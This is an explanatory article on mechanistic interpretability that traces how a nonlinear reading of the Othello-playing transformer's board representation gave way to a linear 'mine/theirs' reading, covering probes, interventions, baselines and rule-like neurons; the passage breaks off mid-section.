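# When a messy first reading of a neural network gave way to a cleaner one

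## What makes a reading of a network messy or clean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear steps in between. Training adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs come close to the targets in the training data. Engineers design the training procedure but not the method the finished network ends up with (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

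A reading of a network is an account of what some part of the network stores and what the rest does with it. Some readings are short, while others need a complicated decoder, a long list of parts, or several algorithms side by side, or leave a remainder nobody can explain. In a handful of well-studied networks, researchers reported a messy reading and later found a shorter one that fitted at least as well. The best-known example is a network trained on the board game Othello, whose record of the board looked nonlinear until researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

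### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation, and the next layer computes its own list from that one. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the incoming numbers, then applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum. The simplest such function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights and b is a list of constants. Each entry of the result is the output of one neuron. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of weighted sums.

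Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and a block of neurons known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ, leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream is

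h_ℓ = h_0 + (the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ),

where h_0 is the list of numbers with which the token starts.

Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher who takes a weighted sum of its entries can split the result into the contributions of individual components and trace where a piece of information came from. But there is little reason to expect any single entry to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream instead.

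### Directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, such as whether a sentence is in French. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of possible activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction, so that two features with directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂ contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ to the activation. The feature may be a complicated function of the input, because only the step from the feature to the activation has to be linear.

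Suppose a network that processes restaurant reviews has an activation of three numbers at some layer (the Othello network has 512). One review produces (1, 3, 2) and another (1, 4, −1), and the direction for "favourable" is (2, −1, 2). We can read the feature from an activation by multiplying each entry by the matching weight and adding the results. The first review scores 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, and the second scores 2 − 4 − 2 = −4. If scores above zero mean "favourable", the first review counts as favourable and the second does not.

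Researchers don't know the direction in advance, so they collect activations from many labelled reviews, fit the weights that best predict the labels, and test them on reviews not used for fitting. The fitted model is called a probe. A linear probe has the form g(Wh + b), where h is the activation and g either leaves the scores unchanged or converts them into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer, as in W₁ReLU(W₂h).

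The difference shows up when the code changes. Suppose favourable reviews now produce (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and unfavourable ones produce (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), so a review is favourable when its outer two numbers have the same sign. No linear probe can separate these four. For any weights, the scores of the two favourable reviews add up to twice the constant b, and so do the scores of the two unfavourable ones, so b would have to be both positive and negative. Two hidden neurons are enough to separate them. If a and c are the outer numbers, ReLU(a + c) + ReLU(−a − c) equals 2 for the favourable reviews and 0 for the unfavourable ones.

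Suppose the researcher had instead asked for only the sign of the first number. The weights (1, 0, 0) read it perfectly from the same four activations. Whether an activation encodes something linearly therefore depends on the target variable, the quantity the probe is meant to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives an example from physics. Newton's law of gravitation uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a network that computes gravitational forces had a neuron whose value was that square, the neuron would be a nonlinear code for distance and a linear code for squared distance.

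Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. With enough hidden neurons, a probe may compute the property itself from other information in the activation, so its accuracy is partly due to its own computation. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with a baseline. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, or on a network with random weights, and counts only the accuracy above that baseline.

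### Interventions and circuits

Even a reliable probe shows only that information is available, and later layers may ignore it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the claim that a feature has become decodable at some layer from the claim that the network uses what the probe decodes to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two. The second claim requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as the reading predicts.

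Adding the direction (2, −1, 2) to the unfavourable review's activation (1, 4, −1) gives (3, 3, 1), which scores 5. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the altered numbers. If the network now predicts five stars instead of one, the direction has an effect on the output. A researcher can also erase a feature by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its direction. For the favourable review (1, 3, 2), that leaves (1/3, 10/3, 4/3), which scores zero. Or the researcher can copy that part of the activation from one input to another and see whether the output changes accordingly.

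Interventions also have weaknesses. Erasing a feature may change nothing because the network holds a second copy elsewhere, and adding a direction may produce the expected effect through a route the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as a full explanation of the mechanism.

To explain a whole computation, researchers describe a circuit, meaning the network parts that carry it out together and the connections between them. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

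### Why researchers expect linear storage

The expectation comes from a layer's first step, which is to take weighted sums. A neuron with the weights 2, −1 and 2 can detect the "favourable" feature directly, and after the ReLU it outputs 3 for the good review and 0 for the bad one. The same-sign code needs two neurons in one layer, then another round of sums to give the answer as a single number. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022. They added that weighted sums are the natural product of a neuron matching its input against a template, and that a network which stores features as directions may apply what it learns about one feature to new combinations. They allowed that nonlinear codes are possible, but their intuition was that such codes are generally inefficient.

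The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store features as directions. Its most famous support predates the transformer and comes from word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But this kind of arithmetic often fails. Lee and colleagues note that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of such analogies on earlier tests and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

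The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. The same survey lists counterexamples, including language models that store the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose to fix this by tying every claim to a particular network, layer, feature and set of inputs. A feature then counts as linearly represented if a linear probe can predict it on those inputs with an average error below a tolerance set in advance.

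Other recent papers split the linear representation hypothesis further. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear storage from linear access, which means being able to recover a feature with a weighted sum, and finds a measurable gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover.

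Nobody has a complete explanation of when linear codes arise. The mathematical results that Lee and colleagues review apply to the last layer of a network, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. One study in their survey found that language models store the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the one between a company and its chief executive. It linked the difference to how often the two names appear together in the training data, though this correlation may not be the full explanation. Linear storage is a sensible first guess with known exceptions, so when a linear probe fails, the network may be one of the exceptions or the probe may have the wrong target.

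### Four kinds of messiness

The simplest kind of messy reading is one in which only a nonlinear decoder can read the network's code. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found this in the Othello network, where the error of their linear probes never fell below 20 per cent while nonlinear probes reached 1.7 per cent.

A network may also appear to use several algorithms for one task. Nanda and colleagues suspected that the Othello network did this, because late in the game the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board was.

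A reading can also be messy because it splits a single quantity into many pieces. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. They found families of features dividing up a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which a network stores a quantity.

Lastly, a reading may leave part of the network unexplained. To take an example from Barez and colleagues, an experiment can show that a particular MLP retrieves facts about Paris without identifying the other components that contribute to the same answer.

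Each of these can be a fact about the network or a by-product of how someone studied it. A method that can only return separate features will cut a smooth curve into segments, whether or not the segments are separate in the network. Two circuits that look like different algorithms may be instances of one formula. An unexplained remainder may be noise, a second mechanism, or just what was left when the researchers stopped. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the messy reading alone, so later work on a case is informative.

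### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is the replacement of a messy reading by a clean one, and the term applies only under three conditions.

Both readings must be of the same network, or of networks of the same kind trained on the same task. Researchers can get tidier internals by training a new network under constraints, such as by forcing most of its weights to zero, but this doesn't show that the first reading of the original network was wrong.

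The later reading must be shorter, counting everything needed to apply it: the decoder's weights, the list of pieces, the algorithms and the exceptions. For an activation of 512 numbers and a question with three possible answers, a linear probe has 1,536 weights and a nonlinear probe with 128 hidden neurons has 65,920, not counting bias terms. The count must also include the rule that defines the target variable. Otherwise a researcher could shorten any decoder by moving its complexity into the labels, in the extreme case by defining the new target as the old nonlinear probe's output.

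The shorter reading must also do at least as well as the longer one in either accuracy or control. Accuracy is how well a reading predicts activations or outputs on new inputs, and control is how reliably interventions based on it produce the predicted change. A shorter reading that fits worse may be a useful approximation, but it does not replace the longer one. Both readings must be tested on the same kind of inputs, since a reading can look clean just because it was tested on easier ones.

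An account can meet all three conditions and still be just a convenient relabelling, and only further tests on the network can rule that out. Researchers have also revised clean readings into messier ones when new inputs or better measurements revealed exceptions.

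## The Othello board that seemed to be stored nonlinearly

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. The player to move must place a disc that traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between it and another disc of the player's own colour, then flips the trapped discs. A single move can flip discs on the far side of the board. A disc's colour depends on who placed it and how many times later moves have flipped it.

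Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The team generated 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not strategy. The lists don't describe the rules, the layout of the board or whose turn it is.

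Training cut the rate at which the network's top prediction was an illegal move from 93.29 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorisation could not explain this. The team trained another copy after excluding every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02 per cent. It seemed that the network must be tracking the board somewhere in its activations.

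### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes had error rates between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer. On a network with random weights, linear probes had error rates of 27 to 29 per cent, so training the network had reduced their errors surprisingly little.

Probes with one hidden layer did far better. Their error fell from 11.3 per cent after the network's first layer to 1.7 per cent after its seventh. On the random network their error stayed above 25 per cent, so they were not on their own working out the whole board from the moves.

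They then tested whether the network used what the probe had found. Suppose the probe reads a board B from the activation x, and the researcher wants the network to continue as if the board were B′, which differs from B in one square. Li and colleagues moved the activation in small steps:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L measures its distance from B′, and α sets the step size. Each step changes the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the prediction closer to B′. Editing a single layer tended to fail because the next layer used older information and restored the disc's former colour. The team therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

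To score the result, they counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves in that list to the number of legal moves missing from it. Every wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board. With it, they averaged 0.12, or about one wrong move in 17 boards. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

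The same technique also showed which squares mattered for a prediction. The team edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top predicted move fell. The squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

The nonlinear probe was accurate, failed on the random network as it should, and gave the researchers precise control over the output. From this evidence, Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". But the probes became more accurate with more hidden neurons, which could have raised a doubt. A complicated code would produce this pattern, but so would a simple code from which the probe had to compute the answer.

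### Neurons that swapped colours every turn

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had not worked on the study, thought its methods looked too powerful. Gradient descent can push an activation far from anything the network produces in a real game, and he expected that someone who understood how the network represented the board could edit that representation more simply. He thought the network either stored the board nonlinearly, in a form later layers could use directly, or stored simpler features linearly, from which the probe computed the colours. He favoured the second explanation but took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

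Nanda found that some individual neurons fired on every other move, on odd moves in one game and on even moves in another. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to fire on black's turns when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. These two conditions are opposites when described by colour, but they are the same when described relative to the player to move, because in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own.

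Further analysis suggested that the neuron also requires C0 to be empty. (Nanda numbered the columns from zero.) These three squares lie on a diagonal, and the pattern of an empty square, then an opposing disc, then one's own disc makes C0 a legal move.

Nanda then trained a linear probe on black's turns only, and it was almost perfectly accurate. The same probe worked fairly well on white's turns if he swapped "black" and "white" in its answers, because the directions for black's and white's turns were nearly the negatives of each other. A linear probe trained on all turns, with colours as labels, had to fit one direction to two opposite patterns, which cancelled out. The core of this work took Nanda about 20 hours.

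By Nanda's account, Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, who had both co-written *Toy Models of Superposition*, had been discussing the Othello result independently of him and disagreed about how to explain it. Olah predicted on record that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear code. Wattenberg, who had also co-written the original Othello study, thought the code really was nonlinear. He later co-wrote the paper that reported a linear code.

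### The board in relative colours

Nanda and colleagues used the trained weights that the original team had released, so both readings are of the same network, but they changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With black, white and empty as labels, linear probes were right at most 75.0 per cent of the time and nonlinear probes 98.7 per cent. With mine, yours and empty, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

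The interventions became simpler too. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α · p_mine

They added the same vector at each layer, scaled by α, without computing a gradient. They reused the original benchmark of 1,000 cases and its method of counting errors, and also tested erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

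| Average errors per board | No intervention | Gradient edits with the nonlinear probe | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gap between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to matter, but the simpler method was at least as good at changing colours and clearly better at erasing discs. It shares a weakness with the old method, since researchers have to edit several layers before the predictions change. Nanda and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote into the stream before the edit, or the network may partly repair its computation after the edit.

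Some of the support comes from attention heads that Nanda and colleagues found without relying on the board probe. Some of these heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves. Each head therefore switches between the odd and even moves in the list from one turn to the next. Such heads would have no obvious use in a network that tracked black and white.

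The new reading also let the researchers trace part of the computation. A square is empty if no one has played on it, which can be read directly from the list of moves. The researchers used the weights to work out what the first layer's attention heads write into the stream when someone plays on a given square, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.862, so the heads were writing "not empty". A probe for empty squares was right 76.8 per cent of the time before those heads had acted and 98.9 per cent immediately afterwards.

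They also found a direction for each square that marks whether the latest move flipped the disc there. When they subtracted it, the network tended to predict moves as if the flip had not happened, averaging 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. The network had not been explicitly given information about flips or the board during training.

This counts as a reversal under the conditions set out earlier. The network is the same, the linear probe has a small fraction of the nonlinear probe's weights, and both accuracy and control are at least as good. The rule for the new labels adds very little to the length of the account, since it only swaps two names whenever the turn changes. The new reading strengthened the earlier claim that the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, and overturned only the claim that the board is stored nonlinearly.

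### Converting one set of labels into the other

Simple algebra shows how one linear probe could fail and another succeed on the same activations. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. With black as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is m·t.

| m (whose disc) | t (who is to move) | Colour = m·t | Absolute value of m + t, minus 1 |
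|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (black) | +1 (black) | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (white) | −1 (white) | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| −1 (theirs) | +1 (black) | −1 (white) | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| −1 (theirs) | −1 (white) | +1 (black) | 2 − 1 = +1 |

Suppose that it is black's turn as often as white's and that t is independent of m. Since colour is mt, the average of colour times m is the average of m²t. m² is always 1, so this equals the average of t, which is zero, and colour is therefore uncorrelated with m. Knowing that a disc is mine gives no information about its colour unless we also know whose turn it is.

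For t, the average of colour times t is the average of mt², which equals the average of m. This is zero only if discs are mine as often as they are theirs. In real games the balance is slightly off, because the opponent has just moved and every move gains discs, so "theirs" is a little more common. Whose turn it is therefore gives a weak clue to a disc's colour. Without that imbalance, a linear probe that had only m and t to work with would minimise its training loss by giving both a weight of zero. (A line drawn by hand could still get three of the four rows right, but the usual training loss does not lead there.)

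The last column of the table gives the same values as the product, and it needs only sums and an absolute value. Since the absolute value of a number z is ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), we can write

colour = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1,

which takes two hidden neurons. This is the same construction that read the same-sign code for restaurant reviews. If the network stores m and t as directions, a probe with one hidden layer can look up both and do the conversion itself. The nonlinearity is then in the probe. Nanda suggested that the original probes had worked this way, though only as a speculation.

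The algebra also shows why the control on the random network could not catch the problem. That control detects a probe that works out the whole board from the moves. Here the probe had to do only the last small step, converting m, and it could not do that on a random network because a random network has not computed m. The probe would also have failed there if the trained network's code had been nonlinear.

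The success of the gradient edits was just as ambiguous, because they should work under either reading. Within a turn, t is fixed, so changing a disc's colour is the same as changing m. A step that moves the nonlinear probe's output from white to black will generally move the activation partly along the mine/theirs direction, and later layers can respond to that part of the change.

### Why the failed probe still scored 75 per cent

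If colour is almost uncorrelated with anything a linear probe can find, 75 per cent looks high. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests judging such scores against two reference points. The floor is how well one can predict the target from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is how well one can predict it from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom. A probe shows that the network has computed something beyond the simple description only if it scores above the floor.

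For a numerical target T, a simple description O and the full input I, Garg defines

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T) and ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known, so the floor is the share of the variation that O accounts for. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg uses accuracy for all three quantities when predicting categories such as black, white and empty. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

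The floor depends on what the simple description contains, and Garg tried three descriptions, each including the one before. The first has only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far it is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. The third description amounts to the board as it would look if no one ever flipped a disc.

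| Simple description | Floor, black/white/empty | Share of headroom recovered by the linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs/empty | Share of headroom recovered by the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

In Garg's rerun, the linear probe for black, white and empty was right 74.5 per cent of the time. This is below the floor of 80 per cent and worse than remembering who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips. The nonlinear probe reached 89 per cent with the same labels, which closed 45 per cent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. With the relative labels, the linear probe reached 98.6 per cent and closed 92 per cent of the gap. The flips are the hard part of tracking an Othello board, and a linear probe can read their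 effects almost completely when the labels are relative.

A rough calculation suggests an even simpler explanation for the linear probe's failure. It may have told empty squares from full ones, which is easy, but barely distinguished the colours. About 46 per cent of the squares in Garg's sample are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest at random would be right 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73 per cent of the time. The linear probe scored 74.5 per cent, and the small excess might come from the imbalance between "mine" and "theirs". The original study's linear probes did slightly better, at almost 80 per cent, but empty squares made up 53 per cent of its data, so the same guessing would have scored about 76 per cent there.

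Garg's figures come from one single-author preprint. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original studies used, and treats their accuracies as lower bounds. The small training set matters most for the nonlinear probe, which scored 89 per cent here and over 98 per cent in the earlier work. A probe that has to learn the conversion from m and t would plausibly need more examples than one that only reads m, so the drop is consistent with the algebra. The floors could also be higher, because a description that included a rule of thumb for flips would predict more of the board. Neither caveat affects the main comparison much, since the two linear probes read the same network and the floors for the two sets of labels are almost equal.

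### Other Othello networks and a chess network

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in Othello networks they trained themselves, so it isn't specific to the released network. In an eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for black and white stayed between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent at every layer, while the accuracy of probes for the relative labels rose from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent after the sixth. They also found that over 99 per cent of the attention heads in the third and fourth layers follow one player's moves.

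The same study gives an example of the difference between information a probe can read and information the network uses. The authors trained networks with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read the relative board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of a deep one. But when they changed the stored board in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match, as they did in a four-layer network.

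In the eight-layer network, single-layer edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probes there were almost perfect, so high probe accuracy did not mean that editing a layer would work. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished using the board by those layers.

*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on one or more variants of the game with different rules. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty worked for every variant, but were less accurate in the early layers and in networks trained on more than one variant. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in an unsupervised test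 that matched their internal features to the board. This result supports the claim that such networks track the board, but it doesn't bear on whether colours are linear in one labelling and not in another.

Chess is a harder test than Othello because it has twelve kinds of piece. It also allowed a test with more data. Linear interventions had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human Othello games was too small. He trained networks of eight and sixteen layers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number of human Othello games, with the moves written out character by character.

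Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of thirteen options, either empty or holding one of six types of piece belonging to either player. The best probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time, against about 75 per cent for the same probes on networks with random weights. Karvonen used the relative labelling, but he trained one set of probes for white's turns and another for black's. On white's turns "mine" and "white" mean the same thing, so these accuracies show that the network represents the board linearly once we know whose turn it is. They don't by themselves show that one direction works for both players, as it does in Othello.

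To test whether these directions control the network's moves, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the matching direction, such as "my pawn on C2", from the residual stream. He then sampled five more moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of legal moves in the sixteen-layer network from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. The effect is strong but less precise than in Othello. In his example, deleting one pawn also weakened the probe's readings of the other pawns. Adjusting the strength of the edit for each move raised the success rate to about 98 per cent, which suggests that part of the shortfall came from using one fixed strength.

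By then, other researchers were treating the board's linear representation as established. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the original Othello network and a chess network of the same design to evaluate a method for finding features automatically. They chose these networks because they already knew many of the features a good method should find.

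### Removing the directions

Even if a linear probe works and edits change the output, the same activation could contain a second copy of the board elsewhere. The mine/theirs directions would then be one of several codes, and an account based on them alone would be incomplete. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested for a second copy at the end of layer 5.

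Singh and colleagues first trained a linear probe for each square on 50,000 games, reaching an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. A probe with three possible answers depends only on the differences between its three scores, so it uses two directions in the activation. The researchers set the part of the activation along those two directions to zero and trained a new linear probe on what remained, using the same games. If the network had kept a second linear copy of the square's state, the new probe could have found it. The new probe's accuracy was 33 per cent, which they describe as no better than random.

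That figure is a little odd, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right almost half the time on ordinary positions. It would make sense if the three answers had equal weight in the score, but the authors don't say whether they did. Either way, the new probe had no useful information left to read.

The test is strong because Singh and colleagues trained a new probe on the edited activations. If they had only run their old probe, it would have failed by construction, whether or not a second copy existed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction cannot show that a network needs it, and describes a case in which removal affected the network's behaviour but did not erase the target from the activations. Singh and colleagues' result rules out another linear copy of a square's state at that layer, but not a nonlinear copy, or one stored at another layer or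 under an earlier move, from which attention heads could retrieve it.

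## What stayed untidy in the Othello network

The mine/theirs directions describe how the network stores the board, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works in the tidiest order, completing the board in its earlier layers and then reading the legal moves from it. They found that late in the game it often doesn't.

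### Legal moves that appear before the board

For each position, the researchers applied linear probes to every layer and recorded the earliest layer at which the probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final step, which converts the residual stream into a score for each move, to the stream after each layer. If the position had N legal moves, they recorded the earliest layer at which the N highest-scoring moves were all legal.

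From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes complete at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Part of the effect could come from requiring every square of the board to be correct. If a probe is right 99.4 per cent of the time on each square and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right in only 68 per cent of positions. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, and both gave the same trend. One required 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, and the other required only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

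They suggest that the network may get by with cruder features in the endgame, such as whether an empty square lies on the border, because few squares are still empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a network can predict moves without tracking the full board. In one of its experiments, a network trained to predict Othello moves was trained further to output the board. It often recovered only as much of the board as it would need to work out the legal moves.

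But the network still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited the stored board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the predictions averaged 0.112 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. So a shortcut that bypasses the board can't be the only way the network produces its output. The network may have several circuits for the same task, or its early layers may produce a rough guess that later layers refine using the board. The layer comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because a correct guess at an early layer may have little effect on the final answer.

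The stored board also becomes less accurate near the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions no layer gets every square right. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network leaves the board unfinished because a shortcut is enough, or learned a shortcut because it has trouble finishing the board. A later result fits the second explanation slightly better. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58. If the shortcut made a full board unnecessary, one would expect this probability to stay low. The original study's much lower error rate of 0.01 per cent counts only the network's top prediction.

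### A board computed by local rules

The network's structure gives us reason to expect trouble with long games. A person can replay the moves one at a time, using the board after each move to work out the next set of flips. That takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the previous move's finished board, because that board is complete only at a late layer, which the current move's early layers can't access.

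In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network, usually called OthelloGPT, gets around this limit with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. To find such a rule, they looked for a square whose probe reading changed between two layers. They measured how much each component had added along the probe's direction, picked a neuron with a large contribution, and repeated the process on that neuron's inputs.

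Their main example involves four neighbouring squares in a straight line, A4, B4, C4 and D4, with A4 on the edge of the board. The detailed working is in a separate note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. Five moves into one game, the network's reading of C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1 (the study numbers layers from zero). One of the neurons responsible, number 421 in layer 1, pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". It appeared to follow this rule:

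if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The rule makes sense because the player who has just moved is now the opponent, so any discs that the move flipped are "theirs". It needs no check on D4, which is one of the four centre squares and is never empty. A neuron in layer 0 checks B4 by firing if nobody played there before A4 was played, which suppresses neuron 421. Three attention heads supply information about earlier moves.

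The rule is sometimes wrong, because a disc on A4 may have flipped discs along the edge or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after the move. In six of these, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, at least one was "mine", but the neuron fired anyway. The probe readings in those seven games were correct by layer 4 at the latest, so later components must have outweighed the mistake.

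This is good evidence for one rule, but the rule accounts for only 20 to 25 per cent of the change at C4 in the original example. The claim that the whole board comes from rules like it is an extrapolation. Lin and colleagues call it their best guess and say they cannot rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

They have broader evidence about how the network gets from the board to legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of squares that make a move legal and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that are each tied to a single move cover 75.2 per cent of all patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

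One reader replied that a long list of local checks can still be a simple algorithm. If a programmer writes a short loop that tests every square in every direction, and a computer runs all the tests at once, an observer who sees only the tests may take them for unrelated rules. The list is still simple if a short description generates all of it. This objection is strong for legal moves, since one sentence of the rulebook generates all 1,036 patterns. It is weaker for the board, because the A4 rule is an approximation that other components have to correct, rather than a special case of the real rule for flipping discs. A short description might generate all the approximations and their corrections too, but Lin and colleagues don't have one.

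Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found a simpler pattern in the attention layers, which seem to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc there. Keeping only a few directions per square in the residual stream, mainly "mine", "yours" and "flipped", reproduced the attention layers' effect on the colour readings with 81.8 per cent accuracy. The MLP layers would then only have to add the latest move and its flips.

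Maar expected individual neurons to flip discs by following readable rules. To test this, he listed possible flips by their direction, length and end square, and matched neurons to each. For a given move, he kept the neurons matched to the flips that applied and replaced all the others with their average activations. The remaining neurons should still have flipped the correct discs, but they did no better than a baseline with every neuron averaged out, except in later layers where many neurons were left in place. Maar calls this mild evidence against his hypothesis. He tested only one family of rules, used a loose standard for matching neurons to them, and warns that his code may contain a bug.

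### Neurons that short rules describe

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is D1 theirs?" and "is E2 mine?". The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. Each prediction could use at most four questions, and they fitted the trees on 6,000 games.

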